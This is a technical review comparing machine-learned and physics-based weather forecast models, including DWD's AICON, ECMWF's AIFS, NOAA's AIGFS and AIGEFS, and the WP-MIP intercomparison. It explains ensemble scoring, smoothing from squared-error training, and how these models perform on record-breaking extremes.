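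ECMWF had a similar problem with version 2 of the AIFS, because the physics upgrade that accompanied it changed how the analysis represents snow on sea ice. In *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) first scored each version of AIFS Single against the analysis it had started from, so both the model and the reference analysis differed between the two scores. In parts of the Arctic, version 2 had errors in two-meter temperature up to 30% larger than version 1.1, though the loss was less evident against observations. When they started both versions from the new analysis and scored both against it, version 2 performed better overall.

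### AICON against ICON

DWD's main comparison covers 180-hour forecasts started at 00 UTC from March 2025 to February 2026, verified against station and balloon observations. AICON had lower RMSE than ICON for most surface variables in the first days of the forecast, and for humidity higher up. In summer its temperature and wind forecasts above the surface were also somewhat better than ICON's. In winter it forecast these less well, and over Europe its temperature and wind errors were generally larger than ICON's, with a temperature bias that grew with lead time.

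AICON's surface pressure forecasts were worse than ICON's beyond about day 2. Its forecasts of the height of pressure surfaces were also significantly worse, especially in winter. Göcke and colleagues suspect that both problems come from small-scale noise that grows in AICON's pressure field during the forecast.

The two models forecast rain about equally well in summer 2025, but AICON had significantly better equitable threat scores for 24-hour totals on the first two days of the forecast, at every threshold. Its frequency bias was also closer to 1 for light rain over three hours and for heavy rain over 24 hours.

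The gains near the surface are more impressive than they look because ICON is a strong reference there. Haiden shows that DWD generally outperformed the other global centers for two-meter temperature and ten-meter wind in winter 2025–26, and he credits this to automatic tuning of ICON's surface parameters. The losses at longer lead times partly result from DWD's decision to leave out multi-step training, which had reduced errors in its 52 km test model.

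### AIFS Single against the IFS

In 2024 Ben Bouallègue and colleagues published a statistical comparison of the IFS and Pangu-Weather, one of the outside models ECMWF was running, with both started from the same analysis. They found comparable skill, but Pangu-Weather's forecasts became smoother and their bias grew at longer lead times. Newer learned models have since moved ahead of the IFS on most standard scores.

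When ECMWF made AIFS Single operational in February 2025, it announced that the model outperformed physics models on many measures, including cyclone tracks, by up to 20% (ECMWF, 2025). The announcement did not break this maximum down by variable or lead time.

*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* evaluates version 1.1, the corrected release, on 2023, the first year after its training data end. For the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface and temperature at 850 hPa (about 1.5 km up) in the northern hemisphere, the AIFS was 12 to 24 hours ahead of the IFS in the medium range. A 24-hour lead means that a six-day AIFS forecast was as good as a five-day IFS forecast. Both models were scored against ECMWF's own analysis, which they also start from and which ECMWF had used to train the AIFS. At 50 hPa, high in the stratosphere, the AIFS's wind forecasts were still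 worse than the IFS's.

Rain scores against stations also improved by about a day on SEEPS, which sorts rain into dry, light and heavy categories according to the local climate. The AIFS had a clearly higher Peirce skill score than the IFS for 1 to 10 mm in 24 hours, but a lower one above 10 mm, where it forecast such amounts too seldom. That fault lowers the Peirce score sharply, as the worked example shows.

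Most of the improvement in rain forecasts came from a final network layer that prevents negative rainfall. When ECMWF retrained the model without that limit on total rainfall, the score fell to roughly that of the pre-operational version. Moldovan and colleagues attributed the gains higher in the atmosphere mainly to additional years of training data.

The 2023 test used IFS cycles 47r3 and 48r1, which ECMWF had replaced with cycle 49r1 three months before the AIFS became operational. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that the new cycle improved medium-range scores outside the tropics by several percent, so the 2023 test overstates the AIFS's lead over the current IFS.

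Their review of 2025 is a better guide, because the AIFS ran beside cycle 49r1 that year. For most variables, the AIFS's medium-range errors were typically 5–15% smaller than the IFS's. The gain for rain was about 10%, or half a day to a day of lead time. The AIFS also placed tropical cyclones much more accurately but made them too weak, so its intensity errors were generally larger.

Haiden reports that IFS forecasts of two-meter temperature have improved by about 1% a year on average and that the AIFS adds a further 10–15%, equivalent to a decade or more of upgrades. But in winter 2025, five-day AIFS forecasts for stations in mountainous areas were worse than those of the IFS, probably because a grid of about 30 km cannot represent narrow valleys. A weather service in a mountainous country could therefore judge the same forecasts differently from one in a flat country. Kocsis and Baran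 found that the IFS did better on raw ensemble forecasts of wind at stations worldwide.

Version 2 of AIFS Single produces less smooth forecasts than version 1.1 and therefore scores slightly worse on RMSE and anomaly correlation, but Chantry and colleagues consider it more useful. ECMWF thus gave up some accuracy on its standard scores for more realistic forecasts, much as DWD had done with AICON. Version 2 also added variables including wave height, for which Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* errors about 10% smaller than those of the upgraded IFS, measured against satellite data.

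### AIGFS against the GFS

Wang and colleagues report that the AIGFS generally improves on the GFS. Its forecasts of tropical cyclone tracks five to six days ahead were significantly better in the North Atlantic and the northwestern Pacific, but its forecasts of cyclone intensity were somewhat worse. Their summary gives no percentages.

The pattern matches ECMWF's experience and has a plausible physical explanation. The surrounding large-scale winds, which learned models forecast well, largely determine where a cyclone goes. Its strength depends on a core only tens of kilometers across, which the AIGFS grid of about 28 km barely resolves and training on squared error smooths further. A forecaster could reasonably rely more on the AIGFS for a storm's landfall location and more on the GFS for its strength.

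### WP-MIP

In all of these results, centers tested their own learned models, and the test periods, truth data and reference physics models differed. The Weather Prediction Model Intercomparison Project (WP-MIP) compares models from many centers under common rules. A working group of the World Meteorological Organization, the United Nations agency for weather, started it in late 2024. By July 2026, McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues had collected 42 sets of forecasts from 11 institutions, including ECMWF, DWD, NOAA and the Met Office.

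The sets come from physics models, learned models and hybrids. A hybrid runs a physics model as usual but continually nudges its large-scale patterns toward a learned model's forecast. The Met Office contributed its physics model and a hybrid guided by an earlier version of ECMWF's learned model.

Each set contains ten-day forecasts for 2024 on a common grid of about 28 km. The organizers chose that year because the training data for many learned models end in 2022. Centers can submit forecasts in two streams. In one, they start from their own analysis, which tests the whole forecasting system. In the other, they all start from ECMWF's analysis, so that differences come from the forecast models.

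The first published scores are for temperature at 500 hPa. Among the physics models that started from their own analyses, the IFS had the lowest RMSE, followed by a cluster of others. Every other physics model improved when it started from ECMWF's analysis, and ICON's error became indistinguishable from that of the IFS. On this measure, ICON's disadvantage came from its starting state, not its equations.

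The NOAA, Canadian and Japanese learned models, all based on GraphCast, had about the same RMSE as the IFS. The IFS outperformed the other centers' physics models, so this supports NOAA's finding that the AIGFS improves on the GFS, using a reference that does not come from NOAA alone. ECMWF's learned model had a lower error than the IFS. AICON's error grew faster than the others', which McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues attribute to training on single three-hour steps.

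The Chinese model had the lowest RMSE beyond day 7 because it suppressed weather patterns that are unpredictable that far ahead, and its forecasts resembled an ensemble average. A center that chose its model by RMSE alone would have picked this one. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues consider competitive scores on the traditional measures necessary but not sufficient for learned models and hybrids.

The bias results differed from the RMSE results. Most of the learned models predicted temperatures that became steadily too cold as the forecast went on, possibly because ERA5 temperatures differ systematically from those in the analyses used for later training. AICON, the only learned model not trained on ERA5, had a stable bias.

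In the second stream, the Canadian and American models had lower errors on days 3 to 7 when they started from ECMWF's analysis. This may be because that analysis was more accurate, or because both models had trained on ECMWF data and work best with similar input. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues plan to test this with AICON, which has not been trained on ECMWF data.

The Canadian and Met Office hybrids had about the same RMSE as the IFS, although each center's physics model alone did worse. The hybrids' errors were 0.1 to 0.2 degrees larger than those of the learned models that guided them, apparently because hybrids keep more small-scale variation.

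One year contains few extreme events. Forecasts every three days also miss much of each tropical cyclone, so a side project collects daily forecasts for cyclones. The archive has no ensembles. Its test year is also becoming less useful for testing new models, because ECMWF trained version 2 of the AIFS partly on data from May to September and December 2024. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues expect other developers' training data to overlap with the test year too, and they have not yet decided how to replace it.

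## Scoring ensembles, and combining learned and physics members

Scores for single forecasts measure how far a forecast was from what happened. An ensemble also gives an estimate of its likely error, which a center has to check too. Scoring the average of the members doesn't check that estimate. If 31 members all predict 10 degrees and another 31 are scattered between 2 and 18 degrees with an average of 10, the two averages get the same RMSE, but a forecaster would treat the two ensembles very differently.

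One case is not enough to judge a probability forecast. If an ensemble puts the chance of a gale at 70% and no gale comes, the forecast may still have been good. A center has to collect many such forecasts and check whether gales followed about 70% of them.

### The continuous ranked probability score

The usual overall score for an ensemble is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. It is the mean distance of the members from the observation minus half the mean distance between the members:

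CRPS = mean |x − y| − ½ mean |x − x′|

Here y is the observation, x is a member, and x and x′ run over every pairing of members, including each member with itself. Lower scores are better, and the score has the same unit as the forecast.

If two members predict 2 and 4 degrees and the thermometer shows 3, each member is 1 degree off, so the mean distance from the observation is 1. The four pairings of members, including each member with itself, have distances of 0, 2, 2 and 0, which average 1. Half of that average is subtracted from the mean distance, so the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A single forecast has no distance between members, so its score is its absolute error, which is 1 for a forecast of 4 degrees.

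| Forecast, with 3 degrees observed | Mean distance from the observation | Half the mean distance between members | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3.9 and 4.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0 and 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The members at 3.9 and 4.1 score almost as badly as the single forecast because they are close together and about 1 degree off. Spreading the members out does not help by itself because they also move away from the observation, as the last row shows. The score is proper, meaning that over many forecasts an ensemble gets its best average score when its probabilities match how often events happen.

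The CRPS also depends on the number of members. If the members and the observation behave like draws from the same distribution, the expected score for M members is proportional to 1 + 1/M. Going from 31 to 62 members then lowers the expected score by about 1.6%, even if the model is no better. The "fair" CRPS removes this effect by not pairing members with themselves.

Centers often report the CRPS as a skill score, the CRPSS, which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's CRPS to that of a reference forecast. A CRPSS of 0.05 means that the model's CRPS is 5% lower than the reference's.

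### Spread and error

A poor CRPS can come from inaccurate members or from members that agree too much, so centers also check the spread, which is the standard deviation of the members around their average. In a well-calibrated ensemble, the observation behaves like one more member, so the spread should match the RMSE of the ensemble average over many forecasts. If the RMSE divided by the spread is above 1, the ensemble is over-confident, meaning its members differ too little for the size of its errors.

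Over-confidence also shows up in a rank histogram. For each forecast, the center sorts the members from lowest to highest and notes where the observation falls among them. With 50 members there are 51 possible places, and if the ensemble is well calibrated, the observation falls in each about equally often. In an over-confident ensemble, the observation falls below or above all the members too often, and the histogram is U-shaped.

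Kocsis and Baran found this U shape in the histograms of wind forecasts from both of ECMWF's ensembles. It was less marked at longer lead times, and the physics ensemble's histogram was consistently flatter than the learned ensemble's. Some of the U shape probably comes from comparing a forecast for a whole grid cell with measurements from a single station.

Over-confidence matters most for rare weather. If no member predicts a gale, a forecaster will put the chance close to zero, but if the ensemble is over-confident, gales will follow such forecasts more often than that.

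Developers made the first learned ensembles by combining several models trained on squared error. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) report in *AIFS-CRPS* that such ensembles tend to have too little spread. Squared-error training blurs each model's forecasts, which leaves them less varied than the weather.

### How NOAA builds AIGEFS

For its learned ensemble, AIGEFS, NOAA first tried running one learned model from many starting states. The forecasts stayed too close together, so NOAA varied the model as well. *Understanding Similarities and Differences* (2025), a NOAA study of an experimental version, describes the method.

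The starting states come from GEFS, the physics ensemble, whose assimilation system produces 30 slightly different versions of the current analysis, all roughly consistent with the observations. The models use different sets of GraphCast parameters, which NOAA saved at several points while it continued to train the network on its own analyses, as Frolov, Wang and colleagues explain in *NOAA's Project EAGLE to Accelerate AI Weather Prediction Advances*. NOAA pairs each of the 30 states with its own set of parameters. The 31st member, the control, combines the unaltered analysis with the standard parameters.

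GEFS also has 31 members and starts from the same states, but it represents model error by adding random changes to its physics calculations during the forecast. Any difference between the two ensembles therefore comes from the forecast models and how NOAA varies them.

### Two cases over the United States

The same study compared the experimental learned ensemble with GEFS in detail for two 16-day forecasts, starting on 27 February and 1 July 2024. These were chosen at random from a set of test cases supplied by NOAA's AI group. The study scored both ensembles over the contiguous United States against NOAA's own analysis. Its stated aim was to understand how the ensembles differ rather than to decide which is better.

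The two ensemble averages had similar errors for two-meter temperature and 500 hPa height, and each had the lower error at times. Their spread differed more. The learned ensemble had less spread than GEFS until about day 10, then caught up, and had more after two weeks. Both ensembles were over-confident before day 10, but GEFS was less so.

Averaging also helped the learned ensemble less. An ensemble's average normally has a lower error than its control, because averaging removes details that the members disagree about. After the first two or three days, the GEFS average consistently had a lower error than the GEFS control. The learned ensemble's average was often no better than its control, and sometimes worse.

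The study relates this to how the members move away from the control. If they scatter evenly around it, their average stays close to the control, and averaging improves the forecast little. The distance between the control and the average, relative to the spread, grew for about 12 days in GEFS but stayed nearly constant in the learned ensemble. The smoothness of the learned forecasts may also contribute, since training on squared error already removes some of the detail that averaging would remove. The learned ensemble's fields varied less across the country than those of GEFS throughout the 16 days.

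The last test checked whether the learned ensemble contained information that GEFS lacked. At each grid point, the study compared the most accurate member of each ensemble. The learned ensemble's best members usually had errors at least as large as those of GEFS's best members. Its worst members were usually no worse than those of GEFS, and often better. The study concludes that GEFS already contained most of the information the learned ensemble could provide. But an ensemble with less spread will tend to have a less accurate best member and a less extreme worst one, so the test partly measures the learned ensemble's lack of spread again.

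Two cases cannot establish which ensemble is more accurate. Thousands of grid points went into each score, but they all lay under the same few weather systems, so the effective sample size is closer to two. A paired test on two cases would need a t-statistic above 12.7 for significance at the 95% level, compared with about 2 for a long parallel run. Even the finding that both ensembles were over-confident is weak, because spread should match error only on average, and a well-calibrated ensemble will sometimes have an error larger than its spread.

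The difference in spread between the two ensembles is better supported, since it does not depend on what the weather did. It appeared in both seasons and agrees with NOAA's earlier tests and other developers' experience. The greater smoothness of the learned forecasts is credible for the same reasons. A few learned members outperformed the rest, but member 2 stood out in the winter case and member 8 in the summer one, so a forecaster could not have known in advance which to trust.

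### Two descriptions of the skill of AIGEFS

NOAA has described the accuracy of AIGEFS in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In October 2025, Wang and colleagues called its performance comparable to that of GEFS. In its December release announcing the new models, NOAA said AIGEFS extended forecast skill by 18 to 24 hours, but in the release's more detailed list it again called the skill comparable to that of GEFS. NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* now reports a gain of an additional day.

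A gain of a day would be large, about as much as centers have typically achieved in a decade of upgrades to their physics models. But the basis of the 18 to 24 hours is unclear. NOAA does not name a score, variable or region for the gain in any of these places. Wang and colleagues refer readers to NOAA Office Note 522, *Development of a hybrid ML and physical model global ensemble system* (2025), for the details. NOAA's catalogue summary of the note describes tests of several ways to build a learned or hybrid ensemble, but includes no skill figure that would support either description.

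Both descriptions could be true of different scores. NOAA's *GEFS Anomaly Correlation Coefficient (2017–2024)* charts the skill of GEFS by the lead time at which its anomaly correlation falls to 0.8 or 0.6. A small difference in correlation can become many hours of lead time. If the correlation falls by 0.06 a day, for example, an ensemble that scores 0.05 higher is 20 hours ahead, though someone comparing 0.65 with 0.60 on a chart might reasonably call the two comparable.

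The anomaly correlation of the ensemble average also does not measure spread. AIGEFS could score higher than GEFS on the large-scale pattern and still only match it on the CRPS if its members are too similar. This would fit the release, in which NOAA says it is still working on the ensemble's ability to produce a range of outcomes.

The figure may also come from newer results, since Wang and colleagues planned a more complete review of the scores a few weeks after their October summary. But newer results would not explain why NOAA still used the word "comparable" in December. Until NOAA ties the extra hours to a particular score, it seems safer to read them as a gain on some measures than as a general lead of a day.

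### Pooling learned and physics members

NOAA also combines the 31 members of AIGEFS and the 31 members of GEFS into one 62-member ensemble, the Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS), which keeps the physics members in use. NOAA runs HGEFS out to 10 days and AIGEFS alone out to 16. HGEFS weights every member equally, so if 20 GEFS members and 11 AIGEFS members predict a gale, the forecast chance is 31 in 62, or 50%.

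A pooled ensemble can beat both of its parts because their errors partly cancel. Let D be the difference between the two ensemble averages. With equal numbers of members, two identities hold for every forecast:

squared error of the pooled average = mean of the two squared errors − D²/4

variance of the pooled members = mean of the two variances + D²/4

The more the two ensembles disagree, the more pooling them reduces the error and widens the spread, compared with the average of the two. Both changes are improvements if the two ensembles are over-confident.

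Suppose the GEFS members average 10 degrees and the AIGEFS members average 14, each with a spread of 1.5 degrees, and the observed temperature is 13. The GEFS average is off by 3 degrees and the AIGEFS average by 1. The pooled average is 12 degrees, also off by 1, so pooling here does as well as the better ensemble without anyone having to know in advance which one that is. The spread rises from 1.5 to 2.5 degrees, which shows the forecaster that the two kinds of model disagree.

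The pooled average can be worse than the better ensemble if the other is much worse. If both make the same mistake, D is small and pooling changes little. AIGEFS and GEFS start from the same states, so pooling cannot remove the errors in those states. It can reduce errors that come from the models, which should differ more because GEFS solves physical equations and AIGEFS uses parameters fitted to data.

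Wang and colleagues report that HGEFS consistently outperformed both GEFS and AIGEFS for all major atmospheric fields, including two-meter temperature and ten-meter wind. It scored better on the CRPSS, on the RMSE and anomaly correlation of the ensemble average, and on the ratio of spread to error. It also appreciably improved forecasts of hurricane tracks, but not of intensity. In its December release, NOAA makes the slightly more cautious claim that HGEFS did better on most major verification metrics. Neither source gives the size of the gain.

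Wang and colleagues also do not say whether they corrected the scores for ensemble size. If they did not, about 1.6% of the gain in CRPS could come from having 62 members instead of 31, though users still benefit from the extra members. Size is unlikely to explain the better ratio of spread to error, which we would expect from the second identity.

These results fit poorly with the two-case study, in which GEFS already contained most of the information in the learned ensemble. But the two tests measure different things. Picking the best member in hindsight does little to show whether errors cancel in an average, and pooling can help even if no learned member is closer to the truth than the best GEFS member. Comparing HGEFS with its parts is also more relevant to what forecasters receive.

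### AIFS ENS against the physics ensemble

ECMWF addressed the lack of spread by training its learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, to reduce the CRPS instead of the squared error. All members use the same parameters. At each six-hour step, the network receives random numbers along with the state of the atmosphere, and different random numbers lead to different forecasts. Lang and colleagues describe the method in detail.

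During training, the members start from the same ERA5 state and differ only because of the random numbers. The score rewards spread between members but penalizes distance from the truth, so the network learns how much the forecasts should differ. In daily use, the members also start from the different states of ECMWF's physics ensemble.

The full-resolution version trained with only two members at a time to save computing. The ordinary CRPS would have been biased for such a small ensemble. The fair CRPS avoids this bias, but if one member is exactly right, the other can take any value without penalty. If the observed temperature is 3 degrees, for example, members at 3 and 100 degrees get a perfect fair score of 0. Lang and colleagues therefore used a mixture of 95% fair and 5% ordinary CRPS, which gives that forecast a penalty of about 1.2 degrees.

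Members trained this way keep their small-scale detail. Lang and colleagues found no visible blurring in ten-day wind forecasts, whereas the AIFS trained on squared error had lost much of its detail. One side effect is that AIFS ENS has no truly unperturbed control. ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* explains that this is because randomness is part of every forecast the network makes.

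AIFS ENS became operational on 1 July 2025. ECMWF (2025) announced gains of up to 20% over physics-based models, including for surface temperature. The scorecard in ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* shows improvements of up to 25% over the physics ensemble, with better scores for upper-air variables. Both the bias and the random error were smaller. These are the largest gains on a scorecard, so they are a poor guide to the typical gain.

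AIFS ENS, the learned ensemble, did worse than the physics ensemble high in the atmosphere, for example for temperature at 100 hPa, about 16 km up. The gap was smaller when the forecasts were scored against weather balloons than against ECMWF's own analyses. In the first days of the forecast, AIFS ENS also looked worse in places against those analyses, but not against stations and balloons. Scoring against the analyses favors the physics ensemble most at short lead times, when forecast errors are still small, so the comparison with observations is more trustworthy at those lead times.

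Kocsis and Baran independently evaluated forecasts of ten-meter wind at 9,246 stations from mid-September to the end of November 2025. The CRPS of the raw AIFS ENS forecasts was about 4% worse than that of the physics ensemble at every lead time. The coarser grid of AIFS ENS may explain part of the gap.

Kocsis and Baran's result differs from ECMWF's comparison for February to September 2024, in which AIFS ENS had the better wind scores at stations in the tropics and the rest of the northern hemisphere. They point to the different period and set of stations. Their test covers one variable and less than three months, so it does not refute ECMWF's scorecard, but it shows that not every user gets better forecasts from AIFS ENS.

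Both raw ensembles had a worse CRPS than a simple baseline made from the last 50 wind observations at each station. After Kocsis and Baran applied statistical corrections, both ensembles were significantly better than the baseline up to day 11, and most of the difference between them disappeared. With the better of the two correction methods, the physics ensemble remained significantly better than the learned one for the first four days and again on day 15. The learned ensemble was slightly better from day 5 to day 12, but not significantly. A weather service that already corrects its wind forecasts station by station would therefore gain or lose little by switching ensembles, except in the first few days.

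## Errors that average scores hide

RMSE, the anomaly correlation and the CRPS all average over many places and days. Severe weather affects only a few of them, so a model can have the best scores on all three and still forecast storms badly. Models trained on squared error are especially prone to this, because squared error favors smooth forecasts over realistic ones.

### Why squared error favors blurring

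Imagine ten grid points in a row. A storm brings wind of 20 m/s to point 5, and the air is calm everywhere else.

| Forecast | Errors | RMSE (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s at point 6 | 20 m/s at two points | 8.9 |
| 10 m/s at points 5 and 6 | 10 m/s at two points | 4.5 |
| No storm | 20 m/s at one point | 6.3 |

The forecast of a storm at point 6 would be the most useful for issuing a warning, because the storm has the right strength and is nearly in the right place. Yet it scores worst, behind even the forecast with no storm, because it is wrong twice, once for missing the storm at point 5 and again for predicting one at point 6 that did not come. Meteorologists call this the double penalty.

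Training on squared error pushes a model toward the average of the possible outcomes, which blurs storms. Suppose a storm will bring 20 m/s winds to one of ten points and leave the rest calm, and that points 5 and 6 are the two equally likely locations. A model that always picks one of them has a mean squared error of 0 half the time and 80 the other half, which averages 40. A model that always forecasts 10 m/s at both points has an error of 20 every time. If the storm is equally likely to be at any of the ten points, the average is 2 m/s everywhere and the forecast no longer shows a storm. The blurring grows with lead time because the storm's position becomes less certain.

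Cloud cover shows the same effect. Skies are most often either clear or fully overcast, but a model that cannot tell which to expect gets the smallest penalty on average by forecasting something in between. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* reports that AIFS Single predicts too many partly cloudy skies and too few clear or overcast ones. *What you need to be aware of when using ECMWF's ML models* (Plumridge and Haiden, 2025) points out that, because wind speed cannot fall below zero, a tendency to forecast low values also helps reduce its RMSE.

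### The spectral check

A power spectrum shows blurring in a forecast. To compute one, an analyst subtracts the average from a forecast field and splits the rest into waves of different lengths. Long waves carry the broad pattern of highs and lows, and short waves carry the detail. The power at each wavelength is the squared size of its waves, and the power at all wavelengths adds up to the variance of the field. The analyst then compares the forecast's spectrum with that of the analysis.

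If the ten points in the example are joined into a ring so that the waves fit, the forecast storm at point 6 has exactly the same spectrum as the real storm, because moving a pattern does not change the amplitude of its waves. The blurred forecast has less power than the real storm at every wavelength, and the loss is greatest at the shortest.

| Wavelength (grid points) | 10 | 5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2 |
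|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the real storm's power in the blurred forecast | 90% | 65% | 35% | 10% | 0% |

A forecast can have a good spectrum and still be wrong, because the spectrum would be just as good if the storm were on the wrong side of the latitude circle. Random noise can also improve a spectrum by adding power at short wavelengths. Spectra and RMSE are useful together because each detects a fault that the other misses.

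Göcke and colleagues computed spectra for all one-day AICON and ICON forecasts valid in July 2025. The two models had almost equal power at wavelengths above 250 km, but AICON had less at shorter ones. The gap was larger at about 5 and 9 km up than at 1.5 km, perhaps because mountains stay in place and make small patterns near the ground easier to predict. Some of the gap came from the training data, since the ICON-DREAM reanalysis has less fine detail than DWD's operational analysis. AICON's pressure field instead had too much power at wavelengths below 200 km, caused by noise that may explain its weak pressure scores.

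ECMWF's single forecasts differ more. Plumridge and Haiden showed that kinetic energy in the physics-based IFS starts to drop off at wavelengths around 100 km. In the machine-learned AIFS Single, the drop starts around 1,000 km on the first day and around 2,000 km on the tenth, so by day ten the model is weakening features the size of a whole storm system.

The activity column on ECMWF's scorecard can miss this loss. It measures how much forecasts vary in total, and large waves account for most of that variation, so a model can have normal activity and still lack detail.

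### DWD's choice of training method

DWD left multi-step training out of AICON after testing it on a 52 km version. It further trained a model that had learned to predict three hours ahead, using sequences of eight steps, or 24 hours. It then ran forecasts twice a day for June 2025 and scored them against observations from stations and weather balloons, with the operational 13 km ICON as the reference.

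The coarse model had a sixteenth as many grid cells as ICON, but its RMSE was lower for most variables above the surface, at most heights and lead times, in the northern hemisphere and the tropics. Results in the southern hemisphere were mixed. Near the surface, the coarse model was worse than ICON in the first days and partly better by the end of the forecast.

DWD then compared the model's spectra before and after the extra multi-step training. The training was the only difference, so it must have caused the loss of detail at scales below 1,000 km. DWD had built a 13 km reanalysis to get fine detail, and it decided not to use multi-step training at any resolution. Three-hour steps also help preserve fine detail, because smaller features can be predicted three hours ahead than six hours ahead.

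The evidence for this choice covers one summer month on a coarse 52 km grid, which DWD used to save computing. It does not show how much accuracy a 13 km AICON would have gained from the extra training, or how much detail it would have lost. Göcke and colleagues find AICON less blurred than other single-forecast models trained mainly on ERA5, but still smoother than ICON.

ECMWF chose a different compromise. It trains AIFS Single on sequences of up to 72 hours, although this increases blurring. For version 1.1, it limited the training to keep forecasts about as smooth as before. Its developers call the balance subjective and note that more aggressive multi-step training can raise the headline scores considerably. A learned model's lead in RMSE therefore depends partly on how much blurring its developers accept, and a center that compares two learned models on RMSE alone may be picking the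 smoother one.

### Weak cyclones, weak winds and false rain

Blurring does the most harm to forecasts of small, intense weather systems. NOAA lists tropical cyclone intensity as an area for improvement in both AIGFS and HGEFS, and leaves the AIGFS fix to future versions. This comes from its December 2025 launch release, reprinted by WeatherNation as *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025).

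Wang and colleagues report that HGEFS forecast intensity less accurately than GEFS alone. This result is the more surprising one, because pooling learned and physics members improved almost everything else. If the learned members make nearly every storm too weak, adding them to the physics members lowers the average intensity instead of canceling errors.

DWD saw the same weakness in April 2026, about five weeks after AICON's official use began, when Typhoon Sinlaku reached category 5 in the western Pacific. Tokyo's typhoon center estimated its lowest pressure at 905 hPa and its sustained wind at 215 km/h. The US Joint Typhoon Warning Center, which averages wind over one minute instead of ten, estimated 890 hPa and 285 km/h. Göcke and colleagues compared forecasts started on 9, 10, 11 and 12 April. ICON's typhoon was not as deep as the real one, and AICON's was weaker still. AICON also smoothed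 the humidity field around the storm.

AICON forecast Typhoon Sinlaku's position more accurately than ICON did on 9 and 10 April, when the storm was still fairly weak. That advantage disappeared as Sinlaku strengthened rapidly over the next two days, and the track AICON forecast on 12 April lay partly outside the range of ICON's whole ensemble. One typhoon is little evidence, but AICON's underestimate of its intensity agrees with what NOAA and ECMWF found over many storms. DWD's forecasters also noticed that AICON often underestimated strong winds nearer Germany.

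AICON also produces unrealistically heavy rain at some coastal grid points after about 72 hours, a fault unrelated to smoothing. The rain always appears at the same points, and both the number of points and the amount of rain grow with lead time. Göcke and colleagues call this "rain-pox" and illustrate it by comparing seven-day forecasts for the Mediterranean with satellite estimates.

AICON does not use its own rainfall as input for the next step, so the growth probably starts in a variable that it does use. Early versions of the AIFS had a similar instability, which ECMWF removed by giving soil moisture less weight in training. DWD is still looking for a fix and cannot rule out that other variables are affected.

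The false rain was easy to miss. It affects so few grid points that it barely changes a global average, and a rain gauge is unlikely to stand at one of them. Forecasters at DWD, the German weather service, mainly judged forecasts for Germany and central Europe up to three days ahead, but the false rain is worst at longer lead times and on coasts outside that region. A center that publishes seven-day forecasts needs to inspect maps for all seven days, including for regions its own forecasters do not cover.

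### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

The largest test of learned models on extremes is *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, *Science Advances*, April 2026). It defines a record as a value beyond anything in ERA5 for the same grid cell and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. The learned models were trained on roughly those years, so each record lay outside their training data for that place and time of year.

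One study counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020 over land outside Antarctica. It compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's name at the time for the single high-resolution forecast of the IFS. Across all weather, the learned models generally had lower RMSE than HRES, except Pangu-Weather on temperature. On the records alone, HRES had lower RMSE than all three at almost every lead time. The gap was widest in the first days and narrowed after day 5.

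The learned models forecast too few record-breaking events and underestimated how extreme they were. Their error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if each model's forecasts were loosely capped near the most extreme value in its training data. The models also tended to fail on the same events, so one learned model is a poor check on another.

The main comparison scored the learned models against ERA5, and HRES against its own analysis. Zhang and colleagues repeated it with versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that start from ECMWF's operational analysis. They scored all the models against that analysis, and HRES still did better. It also did better in 2018. In *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), a press release from his employer, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Zhang advises against relying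 on AI alone for high-risk uses. The study recommends running both kinds of model in parallel.

### Replies to the record study

Scoring only the cases in which a record was broken leaves out false alarms, so a model that forecast a record every day would do well. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged it and added other tests, including one limited to cases where both GraphCast and HRES forecast a record. HRES did better on that one too.

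Selecting only record-breaking days can also make errors grow with the margin above the record, even when nothing is wrong with the forecast. Suppose the record for a place is 38 degrees, and the best possible average forecast for a certain day is 36. If the temperature reaches 39, that forecast is 3 degrees too low, and if it reaches 42, it is 6 degrees too low. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) make this argument in general form in *Beyond the record* and conclude that growing underprediction does not by itself show that a model cannot extrapolate.

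Zhang himself co-wrote one of the replies, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The team ran GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, Aurora and HRES from 708 start times in 2022 and scored all four against the same analysis. For each model, they published the share of records it missed and the share of its forecast records that did not occur. Those rates give the following counts for every 100 records that were broken, pooled over lead times from one to ten days.

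| Model | Heat: caught | Heat: false alarms | Cold: caught | Cold: false alarms | Wind: caught | Wind: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 | 99 | 51 | 43 | 38 | 62 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 30 | 30 | 18 | 9 | 19 |
| Aurora | 27 | 11 | 35 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 18 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 14 |

HRES caught the most records of every kind and raised the most false alarms. It therefore had the lowest error when Biegert and colleagues scored only the records. But it did considerably worse than the learned models at longer lead times on a score that covers all cases and counts a false alarm up to three times as heavily as a comparable miss.

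Which model is better depends on how much harm a missed record does compared with a false alarm. By these counts, someone who uses the forecasts without adjusting them does better with HRES than with Aurora if a miss is worse than about three false alarms for heat records, or about two for wind records. A service that warns of deadly heat would probably judge a miss to be much worse than three false alarms, but it would soon lose public trust if it warned of records twice as often as they occurred.

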